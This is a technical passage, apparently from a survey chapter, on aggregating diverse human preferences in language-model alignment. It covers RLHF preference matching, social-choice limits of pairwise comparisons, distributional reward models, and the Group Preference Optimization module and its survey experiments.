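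When Xiao and colleagues applied this regulariser directly, the language models often produced unnatural text. Perplexity, which is higher when word fragments are less predictable, rose from about 7 to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B. They attribute this to the enormous number of meaningless strings, some of which the reward model scores too highly. They therefore use the entropy term only for responses whose probability under the reference model is at least a threshold $\alpha$, and the usual KL term for the rest. In theory, the policy then matches the reward model's preferences among the responses that meet the threshold.

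They tested this on a public dataset of human judgements of chatbot responses, with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They measured failure as the KL divergence between the policy's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B with $\alpha = 0.3$.

| $\beta$ | Divergence, standard RLHF | Divergence, preference matching | Perplexity, standard RLHF | Perplexity, preference matching |
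|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 5.48 | 5.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 4.91 | 5.57 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 4.82 | 5.64 |

The divergence fell by nearly 30% at $\beta = 1$, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. The rows have different targets because dividing the rewards by $\beta$ also changes the preferences that the policy has to match. The responses also became longer, averaging 254 tokens instead of 108 at $\beta = 1$.

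Even after the improvement, the policy is far from matching the reward model. A policy that gave one response a probability of 99% when the reward model gave it 20% would have a divergence of 1.54, about the same as the average for Llama-2-7B after preference matching. The experiments also compare the policy only with the reward model, so they can't show whether the reward model's probabilities match people's preferences.

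### What pooled comparisons lose

Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which a person sees two responses and picks the better one. Suppose a town is deciding whether to raise its library budget (A), leave it unchanged (B) or cut it (C). Of the residents, 45% rank the options A, B, C; 30% rank them C, B, A; and 25% rank them B, C, A.

| Option | First choice | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
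|---|---|---|---|
| A (raise) | 45% | 45% against B, 45% against C | 45% |
| B (keep) | 25% | 55% against A, 70% against C | 62.5% |
| C (cut) | 30% | 55% against A, 30% against B | 42.5% |

B is the least common first choice but has the highest average win rate, because everybody who doesn't rank it first ranks it second. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons would therefore score B highest, even though B would come last in a survey that asked for one answer.

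*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this is a general property of standard reward learning. The usual model, Bradley-Terry, applies a softmax to the rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$ of two options, so the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $e^{r_i}/(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})$. When fitted to comparisons from many people, it ranks the options by average win rate. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates more points the higher each voter ranks them, produces the same order.

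The proof in Kim and colleagues uses the gradient of the log likelihood. As with cross-entropy in the previous section, the gradient is an observed quantity minus a predicted one, and it is zero at the optimum. For each option,

$$\sum_{j \ne i} P(i \succ j) = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)}},$$

where $P(i \succ j)$ is the share of people who prefer $i$ to $j$. The right-hand side is larger for options with higher rewards, so the rewards must have the same order as the win rates on the left.

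Siththaranjan and colleagues' result requires unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any score to any option. Real data may meet none of these conditions. The outcome can also depend on who judges which comparisons. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), RLHF respects majority preferences if a single person labels each comparison.

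For the library budget, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.48 for B and −0.07 for C. A policy that maximises reward would therefore always choose B. A policy that matched these rewards perfectly, as Xiao and colleagues intend, would choose A 28% of the time, B 45% and C 26%. The population's first-choice shares are 45% for A, 25% for B and 30% for C, so preference matching can reproduce the reward model exactly and still misrepresent the population.

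The two sets of shares would agree if people's choices followed Luce's rule. First-choice shares of 45% for A and 25% for B would then imply that 64% prefer A to B. In this population only 45% do, because all the supporters of C prefer B to A.

The Borda count also depends on which options are listed, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change its winner. Suppose somebody adds a slightly worse version of A, the plan to raise the library budget, and every resident ranks it immediately below A. Because A beats its near-copy every time, its average win rate rises to 63%, while B's falls to 60%. A is now the Borda winner, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C and the first-choice shares are the same.

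### Different ways to aggregate

In the library example, B is also the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each of the other options in a direct majority vote. The Borda winner and the Condorcet winner can differ. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Red wins the Borda count with seven pairwise wins to blue's six, but blue is the Condorcet winner because three of the five people put it first. "The aggregate preference" is therefore defined only once someone chooses a rule for combining the rankings.

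Another possible rule is to choose the option with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward learning ranks options in the same order as average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent, have the same distribution for every option and satisfy a mild regularity condition. The two orders can differ when a minority has a lot at stake. In their example, most users of a college admissions chatbot are from high-income families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, so reward learning teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. If 80% of users lose one point of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten, the average gain is 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover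 the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cares.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use rewards. It treats training as a game in which two policies compete to produce the response people prefer, and it uses the equilibrium policy. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, explain that NLHF always produces the Condorcet winner if there is one. For the library budget, it would choose B every time. It mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, for example when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

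Such cycles may be common when there are many responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how likely they are in a model with random rankings, but real opinions are rarely random. Majority cycles are impossible if the options lie on a scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. Many survey questions plausibly meet this condition.

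Changing the payoffs of the game may not recover the shares. Shi and colleagues replace the share of people who prefer one response to another with a function of that share. They find that the game selects the Condorcet winner for a wide range of functions. These functions only need to treat majorities and minorities differently, so the payoff can be the same for a majority of 51% as for one of 99%. They also prove that no smooth payoff function can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a target distribution, even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

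### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the comparison. Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the scores for response $a$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

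$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. Training chooses the parameters that make the observed comparisons most likely. A large spread suggests that people disagree about the response or judge it by different standards.

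One test of the method used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some people chose the more helpful response and others chose the more harmless one. The training data didn't record which standard applied, but the method still detected the conflict. The statistic $r^2$ gives the proportion of the variation in scores that the responses explain, so hidden context should lower it. With the bell-curve version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

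The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The version with fixed scores did so 32% of the time when it compared responses by their average scores, but only 13% when it compared them by the bottom 1% of each distribution. It recognised helpful responses with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

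A distribution of scores for each response doesn't determine what share of people prefers each one. The loss treats the scores for two responses as independent draws, so it doesn't capture whether the people who like one also like the other. In the previous section's example, half the population wants the pony and the other half wants either of two near-identical bicycles. Each of the three options could score 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest. Independent draws from these identical distributions would make each option the favourite a third of the time, but half the population prefers the pony.

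*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes learning a set of complete reward functions, each representing a coherent viewpoint, and training a separate policy for each. One function could give both bicycles high scores while another gives both low scores. The method doesn't require group labels. But if it matches only the pooled comparisons, it can't always recover the first-choice shares, because different populations can produce the same pooled comparisons.

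### Recovering shares from comparisons

Kim and colleagues prove that a method given only pairwise comparisons cannot always recover the share of people who rank each option first, however much data it has. Their example uses two populations that rank three options. In the first population, a third of people rank them 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 1, 3 and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. In the second, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and one third rank them 3, 2, 1. In both populations, two thirds of people prefer option 1 to option 2, 1 to 3, and 2 to 3. Yet in the first population each option is the first choice of a third of people, while in the second the shares for options 1, 2 and 3 are two thirds, zero and one third.

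The comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Anybody whose first choice is option $i$ prefers it in every comparison, so the option's share can't exceed its lowest win rate, $u_i$. For the library budget, the limits are 45% for A, 55% for B and 30% for C. Kim and colleagues propose choosing each option in proportion to its limit:

$$\pi_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

The limits sum to 1.30, so each option's probability is at least 1/1.30, or about 77%, of its first-choice share. The table compares this rule with the other methods.

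| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice shares | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Maximising the fitted reward | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| NLHF | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Softmax of the fitted rewards | 28% | 45% | 26% |
| Rule of Kim and colleagues | 35% | 42% | 23% |

Their rule still overestimates B, but it doesn't exclude any option that somebody ranks first. They prove that no rule can always include every such option and also always choose the Condorcet winner, even with perfect information about everybody's preferences. The proof needs only two options. If 60% prefer the first, a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner must give it 100%, which leaves nothing for the option the other 40% prefer.

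A parameter in a modified version of the rule shifts probability towards the Condorcet winner, which made it possible to measure the trade-off. The experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It measured how often people preferred each policy's recommendation to a random film, and the lowest ratio of any film's probability to its first-choice share. This ratio is 1 for a perfect match.

| Policy | Win rate against a random film | Lowest ratio to first-choice share |
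|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.778 | 0 |
| NLHF | 0.771 | 0 |
| Proportional rule | 0.599 | 0.487 |

The evidence for language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated preferences between ten colours. The lowest ratio was 0.09 with their rule and 0 with DPO, so even with their rule at least one colour received less than a tenth of its proper share. On questions where GPT-4.1 simulated human judges with different levels of expertise, the ratios were almost the same, 0.143 with their rule and 0.132 with DPO.

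GPO learns from survey shares, so it doesn't have to infer first choices from pairwise comparisons. But shares don't contain all the information in people's rankings either. Suppose the 45% who want a larger library budget ranked the options A, C, B instead of A, B, C. The first-choice shares would be unchanged, but C would beat A by 55% to 45% and B by 75% to 25%. First-choice shares alone therefore can't show whether B or C is the better compromise.

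### Averaging scores and averaging people

The choice between scores and shares also matters when combining groups. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and the shares who say yes are 0.9 and 0.4. The share in the combined population is 0.65, but averaging the groups' log-odds (2.20 and −0.41) gives 0.90, which corresponds to a share of 0.71.

The discrepancy arises because the function that turns log-odds into shares is curved. If the log-odds have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and $\sigma$ is this function, the average share is approximately

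$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma''(m)\,v.$$

For the two groups this gives 0.64, close to the true 0.65. The correction is zero if the groups agree and grows as they move apart. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a similar result for RLHF, that pooled training differs from averaging individuals' choice probabilities by a term that depends on the variance of their preferences.

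The error can be much larger when one group almost never chooses an answer. If half of one group and 0.1% of the other choose it, the combined share is 25%, but averaging the log-odds gives 3%. A method that averages scores would therefore greatly understate support for that answer.

For groups that don't overlap and together include everybody, Wu and Bodhwani give the correct formula:

$$P_H(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g\, P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

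where $w_g$ is the proportion of the population in group $g$. It doesn't apply directly to the overlapping groups in OpinionQA.

The formula can't be used to recover group shares from the total, because many combinations of shares give the same total. In Wu and Bodhwani's example from the first section, a model swaps the preferences of two equal groups but still matches the overall population exactly. This error may be acceptable in a system used only for national totals, but not in one that reports what each group thinks. Evaluating smaller groups reveals more of these errors, but the observed shares become less certain because each group has fewer respondents.

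### Which target is right

The strongest reason to match the share of people who hold each preference is that some tasks require those shares. Xiao and colleagues describe a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers divide 90% to 10% or 20% to 80%, and naming only the more popular dish leaves out the demand for the other. Similarly, if 41% of a country disagree with the majority, a survey forecast of 0% disagreement is wrong.

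Matching the population's shares also keeps minority preferences in the output, makes small changes in opinion produce small changes in the output, and is harder to manipulate. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of voters rank three options 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 1, 3; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Option 1 wins the Borda count, but option 2 wins if the 45% falsely rank option 1 last. Under a rule that chooses each option with probability equal to its first-choice share, the same voters can't raise option 2's probability above 45% by lying. Economists call this rule random dictatorship because it is equivalent to picking a person at random and following their first choice.

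The main objection to drawing a library budget at random is that a town can adopt only one, and the draw would often produce a bad result. With probabilities of 45% for A, 25% for B and 30% for C, a resident would have a 38% chance on average of getting their least favourite budget. If the town chose B, nobody would get their least favourite. Random selection would also give residents their first choice less often than always choosing A, 36% of the time compared with 45%.

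These figures are an argument against sampling decisions from the distribution, but not against predicting it. A system can report that 45% want a larger budget, 25% want no change and 30% want a cut, and leave the decision to the council or a separate voting rule. Wu and Bodhwani also accept that aggregation can be useful when a system has to choose an action. Predicting the distribution first lets people see how much disagreement the decision overrides.

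The distribution contains enough information for the decision on some questions but not others. If the options lie on a scale and everybody prefers those closer to their own position, the median first choice is a Condorcet winner (Duncan Black's median voter theorem). The library budget is such a case, with 45% choosing A and another 25% choosing B, so the median resident wants B. The same calculation would work for many questions with answers from "often" to "never". For options without an order, such as candidates or colours, a decision-maker would also need people's lower-ranked preferences.

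*Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies rules for repeated decisions that give each group influence in proportion to its size over the whole sequence. A group with 30% of the population could then get its way on some occasions without any choice being random. This approach suits a chatbot that answers thousands of prompts better than a town that sets one budget, but a group might win on questions that matter little to it and lose on those that matter most.

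Another objection is that popularity doesn't make an answer true or acceptable. If 30% of people believe that a safe vaccine is dangerous, a chatbot shouldn't tell 30% of its users so. It also shouldn't endorse violence against a minority as often as the public does. Xiao and colleagues limit preference matching to prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. Someone still has to decide which prompts qualify, and people disagree about that too. The objection is weaker against a system that only describes opinion, because it can report that 30% believe the vaccine is dangerous and add that they are mistaken.

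## The Group Preference Optimization algorithm

GPO predicts a group's opinion on questions that no survey has asked the group. It uses a small neural network, which Zhao and colleagues call a preference module, alongside a language model. The language model turns text into embeddings and is otherwise unchanged. The preference module takes examples of a group's answers and produces a score for each option of a new question.

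GPO trains one module on many groups so that it learns to infer a group's preferences from examples, an approach called meta-learning. For a new group, the module takes the group's examples as input, and its weights don't change. Fine-tuning the language model on each group's answers would instead produce a separate version of the model for every group, and most groups have supplied too few answers for that to work well.

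A user could also put the examples into the language model's prompt, which requires no training. But unlike the module, which is trained only on this task, the language model has had no training in it. A user can combine the two approaches by including a carefully written prompt in the text that the language model embeds.

### The training loop

Before training starts, GPO joins each question to each of its options, embeds the resulting texts with the language model, and stores the embeddings. The model computes a list of numbers for every word fragment in a text, and the embedding is the average of these lists. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, this average worked better than the last fragment's list alone.

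Averaging makes the embeddings of a question's options very similar. The language models in these experiments process text from left to right, so the numbers for the question's words are the same whichever answer follows. If a question has 40 fragments and an answer has two, about 95% of the average is the same for every option. To predict that 53% of Spaniards say "never" and 9% say "often", the module has to use the differences in the remaining 5%.

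Embeddings also keep the input short. If the context contains 100 questions with four options each, and each question-and-option pair is 50 tokens long, the raw text would be 20,000 tokens, but the module receives only 400 embeddings. The computation a transformer needs to compare its inputs grows with the square of their number, so this part becomes 2,500 times smaller.

At each training step, the program picks a group at random and draws a context size $m$. It then randomly splits the group's $n$ tuples into $m$ context tuples and $n-m$ target tuples, keeping all the options of a question in the same set. The module predicts the target values from the context, and the program adjusts the module's weights to make the true values more probable.

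The published pseudocode draws $m$ from the range 1 to $n-1$, but in the experiments it ranged from 10 to 100. In the notation, $m$ is the number of tuples, but in the comparisons with other methods it seems to be the number of questions, each of which supplies several tuples. Varying $m$ trains the module to predict from both small and large amounts of evidence.

Random splitting creates a very large number of training tasks from a small dataset, but it doesn't add groups. The OpinionQA experiments have only 22 groups in total, so the module has few examples of how preferences vary between groups.

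### The objective

The objective that Zhao and colleagues give is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g,m}\left[\log p_\theta\big(y^g_{m+1:n} \mid x^g_{1:n},\, y^g_{1:m}\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the module's weights, and $1{:}m$ means items 1 to $m$. The bracketed expression is the log probability that the module gives to the true target values, given all the embeddings and the context values, and $\mathbb{E}_{g,m}$ is its average over random groups and context sizes. A higher value is better, so training has to maximise $L$ or minimise its negative, although the pseudocode describes $L$ as a loss to be minimised.

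A joint probability for hundreds of target values is difficult to model. GPO therefore assumes that the target values are independent of each other once the context and the target texts are known. The probability of all the values is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm inside the brackets becomes a sum:

$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y^g_i \mid x^g_{1:n},\, y^g_{1:m}\big).$$

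The assumption is false for answers to the same question, because their shares sum to 1. If 70% of a group answer yes to a yes-or-no question, 30% must answer no. It is also doubtful for answers to different questions. If a group is more religious than its context answers suggest, the module will probably underestimate both how many members pray daily and how many attend services.

Nguyen and Grover, whose architecture GPO adapts, warn that this assumption can be very strong. They tested it on curves drawn at random from three families, giving the network some points on a curve and having it predict others. A version that predicted the points one at a time, using earlier target points to predict later ones, had a higher log likelihood than the independent version in all three families (1.63 against 1.39 in one). Zhao and colleagues found no such benefit for survey answers. This may be because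 the two papers used different measures. Log likelihood improves when a model accounts for how its errors are related. The alignment score depends only on the forecast for each question, so accounting for related errors doesn't raise it.

### How the transformer processes the tuples

The module is a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models. A language model's inputs, called tokens, are word fragments, but each token in GPO is a whole preference tuple, with the embedding $x_i$ and the value $y_i$ joined end to end. For a target tuple, whose value is unknown, GPO uses 0 in place of $y_i$.

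Transformers combine information from different tokens through attention. Each token $i$ produces three lists of numbers, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ (not to be confused with the preference value $y_i$). The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the value lists:

$$\sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{q_i \cdot k_l}}.$$

A softmax produces the weights, and a token influences token $i$ more if its key matches $q_i$ more closely. For example, the token for "raise the library budget" could give a large weight to a context token about spending on museums and a small one to a token about parking.

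A mask restricts which tokens enter the sum. In GPO, context tokens attend to each other, and target tokens attend only to context tokens. No token attends to a target, so the module can't treat the 0 in a target token as an observation that nobody chose the option.

Language models normally add a positional encoding to each token to record its place in the sequence, because word order affects meaning. GPO leaves out positional encodings because the order of the tuples carries no information about the group. Each token already contains both a text and its value, so the module doesn't need positions to match them up.

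These choices give the module two properties. Let $f(C, X)$ be the list of predictions for target texts $X$ given context tuples $C$, and let $\pi$ be any reordering. Context invariance means that reordering the context changes nothing:

$$f(\pi C, X) = f(C, X).$$

Permutation invariance holds because a weighted sum is the same in any order. Twelve context tuples can appear in 479,001,600 orders, and a transformer with positional encodings would have to learn from data that these orders are equivalent.

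Target equivariance means that reordering the targets reorders the predictions in the same way:

$$f(C, \pi X) = \pi f(C, X).$$

Without it, the forecast for "never justified" could depend on whether that option came first or last in the list of targets.

With this mask, adding or removing a target does not change the scores of the others, which is a stronger property than equivariance. This is convenient if questions arrive one at a time, but it also prevents the module from comparing a question's options with each other, which would help it correct for near-identical options. A different mask could allow this comparison and still be equivariant.

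Neither property covers the order of options inside the embedded text. If that text lists the possible answers, reordering them changes the embedding and may change the prediction.

### Origins, likelihood and size

Nguyen and Grover designed transformer neural processes for the general problem of predicting an unknown function from a few of its values. In one test, the network had to complete an image of a handwritten character from 100 known pixels. In GPO, each group corresponds to a function that assigns a preference value to every question-and-option pair, and the survey answers are the known values. Earlier neural processes often represented the unknown function with a random summary variable, which made the likelihood difficult to compute. Transformer neural processes avoid this by predicting directly from the known values. GPO uses the same factorisation as their "diagonal" variant,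 which treats targets as independent.

In Nguyen and Grover's version, each prediction is a normal distribution. The network outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and the log probability of the true value is

$$\log p_\theta(y_i \mid \dots) = -\frac{(y_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} - \ln \sigma_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi.$$

The expression penalises a large error less if the network has also predicted a large $\sigma_i$, but the second term penalises predicting a large $\sigma_i$ everywhere. The network therefore learns to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. With a fixed $\sigma_i$, maximising this expression is the same as minimising squared error. A normal distribution is an awkward choice for shares because it gives some probability to values below 0 and above 1.

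The GPO paper doesn't specify its likelihood, so it's unclear whether the module's outputs are suitable inputs for softmax (see the section on softmax). Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, describe GPO as trained with cross-entropy, but they had adapted it to predict which of two chatbot responses a user would choose. The target there is 0 or 1, for which cross-entropy is the natural loss, so their description doesn't settle which loss the survey version used.

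The module has 6 layers, each with 4 attention heads (sets of queries, keys and values that work in parallel) and a small feed-forward network of width 128. If the tokens also have an internal width of 128, the six layers contain about 0.6 million weights. Converting the 4,096 numbers of an Alpaca-7B embedding to that width would take another 0.5 million. The total of roughly 1.1 million is about one six-thousandth of the size of Alpaca-7B.

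### From a new group's answers to its shares

Suppose researchers have trained the module on surveys of many towns and now want to predict how opinion in a new town splits over the library budget. The town's residents have already answered three other questions. The figures in this example are invented.

| Token | Question | Option | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a swimming pool? | Yes | 0.60 |
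| 2 | | No | 0.40 |
| 3 | Are local taxes too high? | Too high | 0.35 |
| 4 | | About right | 0.50 |
| 5 | | Too low | 0.15 |
| 6 | Keep the museum free? | Yes | 0.70 |
| 7 | | No | 0.30 |
| 8 | What should happen to the library budget? | Raise | 0 (padding) |
| 9 | | Keep | 0 (padding) |
| 10 | | Cut | 0 (padding) |

All ten tokens enter the module together. Tokens 1 to 7 exchange information, and tokens 8, 9 and 10 each receive information from those seven but not from each other. After the last layer, the program reads only the scores for the three targets. Suppose they are 0.8 for "raise", 0.5 for "keep" and 0.1 for "cut". Their exponentials are 2.226, 1.649 and 1.105, which sum to 4.979, so the predicted shares are 45%, 33% and 22%.

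If the town's true shares are the 45%, 25% and 30% from the previous section, the module is right about "raise" but underestimates support for a cut. Its alignment score, based on Wasserstein distance, is 0.96, compared with 0.925 for a prediction that gives each option a third.

For a second town, only the seven context values would change, while the texts and the module's weights would stay the same. If 25% of its residents wanted the pool and 60% thought taxes were too high, the scores might be −0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, which give shares of 18%, 39% and 43%. The module doesn't receive either town's name or any description of its residents.

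What makes this possible is that answers to different questions vary together across the training groups. Suppose that, on average, 50% of people in the training towns want a pool and 40% want a larger library budget, and that each additional 10 points of support for the pool goes with 6 more for the library. A module that had learned only this pattern would predict

$$40\% + 0.6 \times (60\% - 50\%) = 46\%$$

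for the first town. If the two answers were unrelated across the training towns, the slope would be 0 and the best prediction would be the average of 40%, however many residents had answered the question about the pool. A group whose opinions combine in a way that no training group's do would be hard to predict for the same reason.

The average of 40% is available because the training towns also answered the library question. The groups in the published experiments share their questions too, so a module can learn how other groups answered the target question before it receives the new group's context.

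### Predicting shares and changing what a model writes

GPO does not change how the language model itself answers. Its answers to a question about the library budget would come from the same distribution before and after the module's training. Ryan and colleagues describe the module as a transformer that maps embeddings to rewards and is independent of the language model.

On their project page, Zhao and colleagues describe "GPO-aligned LLM output distributions" that resemble those of real groups. This wording can be misleading, because the module predicts these distributions without using the probabilities that the language model would give to the answers. A high alignment score therefore shows that the embeddings and a few examples are enough to predict how a group's answers are distributed, but not that the language model expresses the group's views.

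A program can easily answer a multiple-choice question by drawing an option at random in proportion to the predicted shares. Over many draws, 45% of the answers for the first town would be "raise". Essays and advice have no fixed list of options, so the module's scores have to influence the text in some other way.

### Proposed extensions to long answers

Zhao and colleagues propose two versions of GPO for long answers, each for a different kind of feedback, but they tested GPO only on multiple-choice questions.

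With relative feedback, each context example contains two responses to a prompt and a label for the one the group prefers. The module learns to predict this label for new pairs. To answer a prompt, the language model writes $n$ candidate responses and the module judges every pair. Each candidate then has a predicted win rate,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} p(i \succ j),$$

and the system returns the candidate with the highest one. This is a form of best-of-$n$ sampling. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and sixteen make 120, so the number of texts to embed rises quickly. Ranking by average win rate is also the Borda count from the previous section, so the presence of several similar candidates can change which one wins.

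Ryan and colleagues tested this idea on individual users with their adaptation. They put both responses into a single text, embedded it and trained the module to output 0 if the user preferred the first response and 1 if the user preferred the second. It identified the preferred response 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This design does not guarantee consistent predictions when the two responses are swapped, although a program could average the results from both orders.

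With absolute feedback, each context example is one response with a rating, for instance from 1 to 7, and the module learns to predict the rating. The system again generates $n$ candidates and picks the one with the highest score, but it needs only $n$ embeddings. A single rating per response gives little information about disagreement within the group, since an average of 4 could mean that everybody gave a 4 or that half gave a 1 and half gave a 7.

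Both versions make the system slower because the language model must write several responses for each one it returns. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues suggest using the module as a reward model and training the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm for RLHF. Srewa and colleagues also suggest using the module's predictions to create training data for DPO. These methods do change what the language model writes, and Zhao and colleagues warn that they could reproduce a group's harmful preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, a 2026 paper, continues this line of work with transformers that adapt a reward to preferences absent from their training data.

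Picking the highest-scoring response discards the distribution GPO was built to predict. In the first town, a best-of-$n$ system would argue for a larger library budget whenever one of its candidates did, and the 55% of residents who want something else would have no effect on the result. It would do the same if "raise" had 90% support. Training with PPO has a similar effect because stronger optimisation can concentrate probability on a few responses favoured by the reward, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out.

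Choosing among the candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to the predicted shares, doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the language model writes ten responses, of which eight argue for raising the budget, one for keeping it and one for cutting it. If each response has a weight equal to the share for its position, the total weights are 3.6, 0.33 and 0.22, and the system picks a response arguing for a larger budget 87% of the time. To correct this, the system would have to divide each weight by the number of candidates that take the same position, which requires sorting the free-text responses by position first.

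Another approach is to reward a language model for describing the group's preference distribution correctly. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) ask the model to state a share for every option and reward it according to how closely these shares match those predicted by a GPO-type module. An answer that assigned 100% to the most popular option would earn a low reward on any question that divides the group.

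## Experiments on groups the predictor has not seen

The main evidence for GPO comes from the experiments in the 2023 paper, in which Zhao and colleagues trained the preference module on some groups and tested it on others. The embeddings came from Alpaca-7B and Llama2-13B-chat, two open language models from 2023 that are much weaker than today's. The prompting results came from the same two models, so those results may not hold for newer models.

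### Design and baselines

The OpinionQA experiments covered 22 US groups and 500 contentious questions. Zhao and colleagues trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups (about 9, 13 or 18) and tested on the rest. On GlobalOpinionQA they used 14 countries and 2,554 questions, so the 80% split left only about three countries for testing. They ran each split with three random seeds. The countries are a better test of generalisation to unseen groups because, unlike the US groups, they don't overlap.

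Every method that learned from a test group's answers received the same number of example questions, 15 with Alpaca-7B and 20 with Llama2-13B-chat. The number was limited because the examples in the few-shot prompt had to fit into the language model's input. The table lists GPO and the seven baselines.

| Method | How it predicts a test group's shares | Data from other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Gives every option the same share | None |
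| Unsteered model | Takes the language model's own probabilities for the options | None |
| Group prompt | Does the same after a prompt that describes the group | None |
| Few-shot prompt | Does the same after a prompt that gives the group's shares on the example questions | None |
| Per-group fine-tuning | Trains the language model on answers drawn from the group's shares on the example questions | None |
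| Per-group reward model | Trains the language model to output those shares as numbers | None |
| In-context fine-tuning | Trains the language model on few-shot prompts about the training groups | All training groups |
| GPO | Trains the preference module on the training groups | All training groups |

Zhao and colleagues tried three wordings of the group prompt and reported the best. One gave the person's region as the answer to a survey question, another gave it as a short self-description, and the third told the model to answer as if it lived in that region.

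Only in-context fine-tuning and GPO learn from other groups. With 18 training groups, GPO can learn from about 9,000 observed distributions on OpinionQA, while per-group fine-tuning can learn from only 15 or 20. GPO's lead over the other six methods therefore reflects this extra data as well as the algorithm.

### Results

GPO had the highest alignment score on both datasets, with both language models. Averaged over the models and splits, it scored 7.1% higher than in-context fine-tuning on OpinionQA and 8.4% higher than the next best method on GlobalOpinionQA. With Alpaca-7B, GPO scored 0.920, 0.926 and 0.946 on the three OpinionQA splits. If GPO scored similarly with Llama2, in-context fine-tuning averaged about 0.87 on OpinionQA. In-context fine-tuning also took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO on the same graphics card.

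With Alpaca-7B on GlobalOpinionQA, in-context fine-tuning came third. Per-group fine-tuning apparently came second, so a model trained on 15 questions from the test country did better than one trained on several other countries. In-context fine-tuning may therefore be a weak baseline that makes poor use of what it learns from other groups.

The language models did badly without training. On OpinionQA, unsteered Alpaca-7B scored about the same as the uniform distribution and Llama2-13B-chat scored lower. Zhao and colleagues suggest that safety training pushed Llama2 towards the least harmful option. Describing the group in the prompt helped, but giving examples of its answers made predictions worse than the unsteered model's.

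Zhao and colleagues think the format of the few-shot prompt was too different from the models' training data. The instruction may also have contributed, because the prompt gives a group's percentages on the example questions and then asks the model to select one option as a member of the group. A model that predicted that 60% of the group would choose A could reasonably put nearly all its probability on A, which would be far from the group's shares.

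Zhao and colleagues also tested Llama2-13B on one country, Nigeria, varying the number of examples from a few to about 200. GPO's score improved with fewer than ten examples. The few-shot prompt improved at first, then levelled off, and its results varied more between seeds. Per-group fine-tuning and the reward model improved slowly, and in-context fine-tuning was limited by how many examples fit in the model's input. Results for a single country can't show how many examples a typical group needs.

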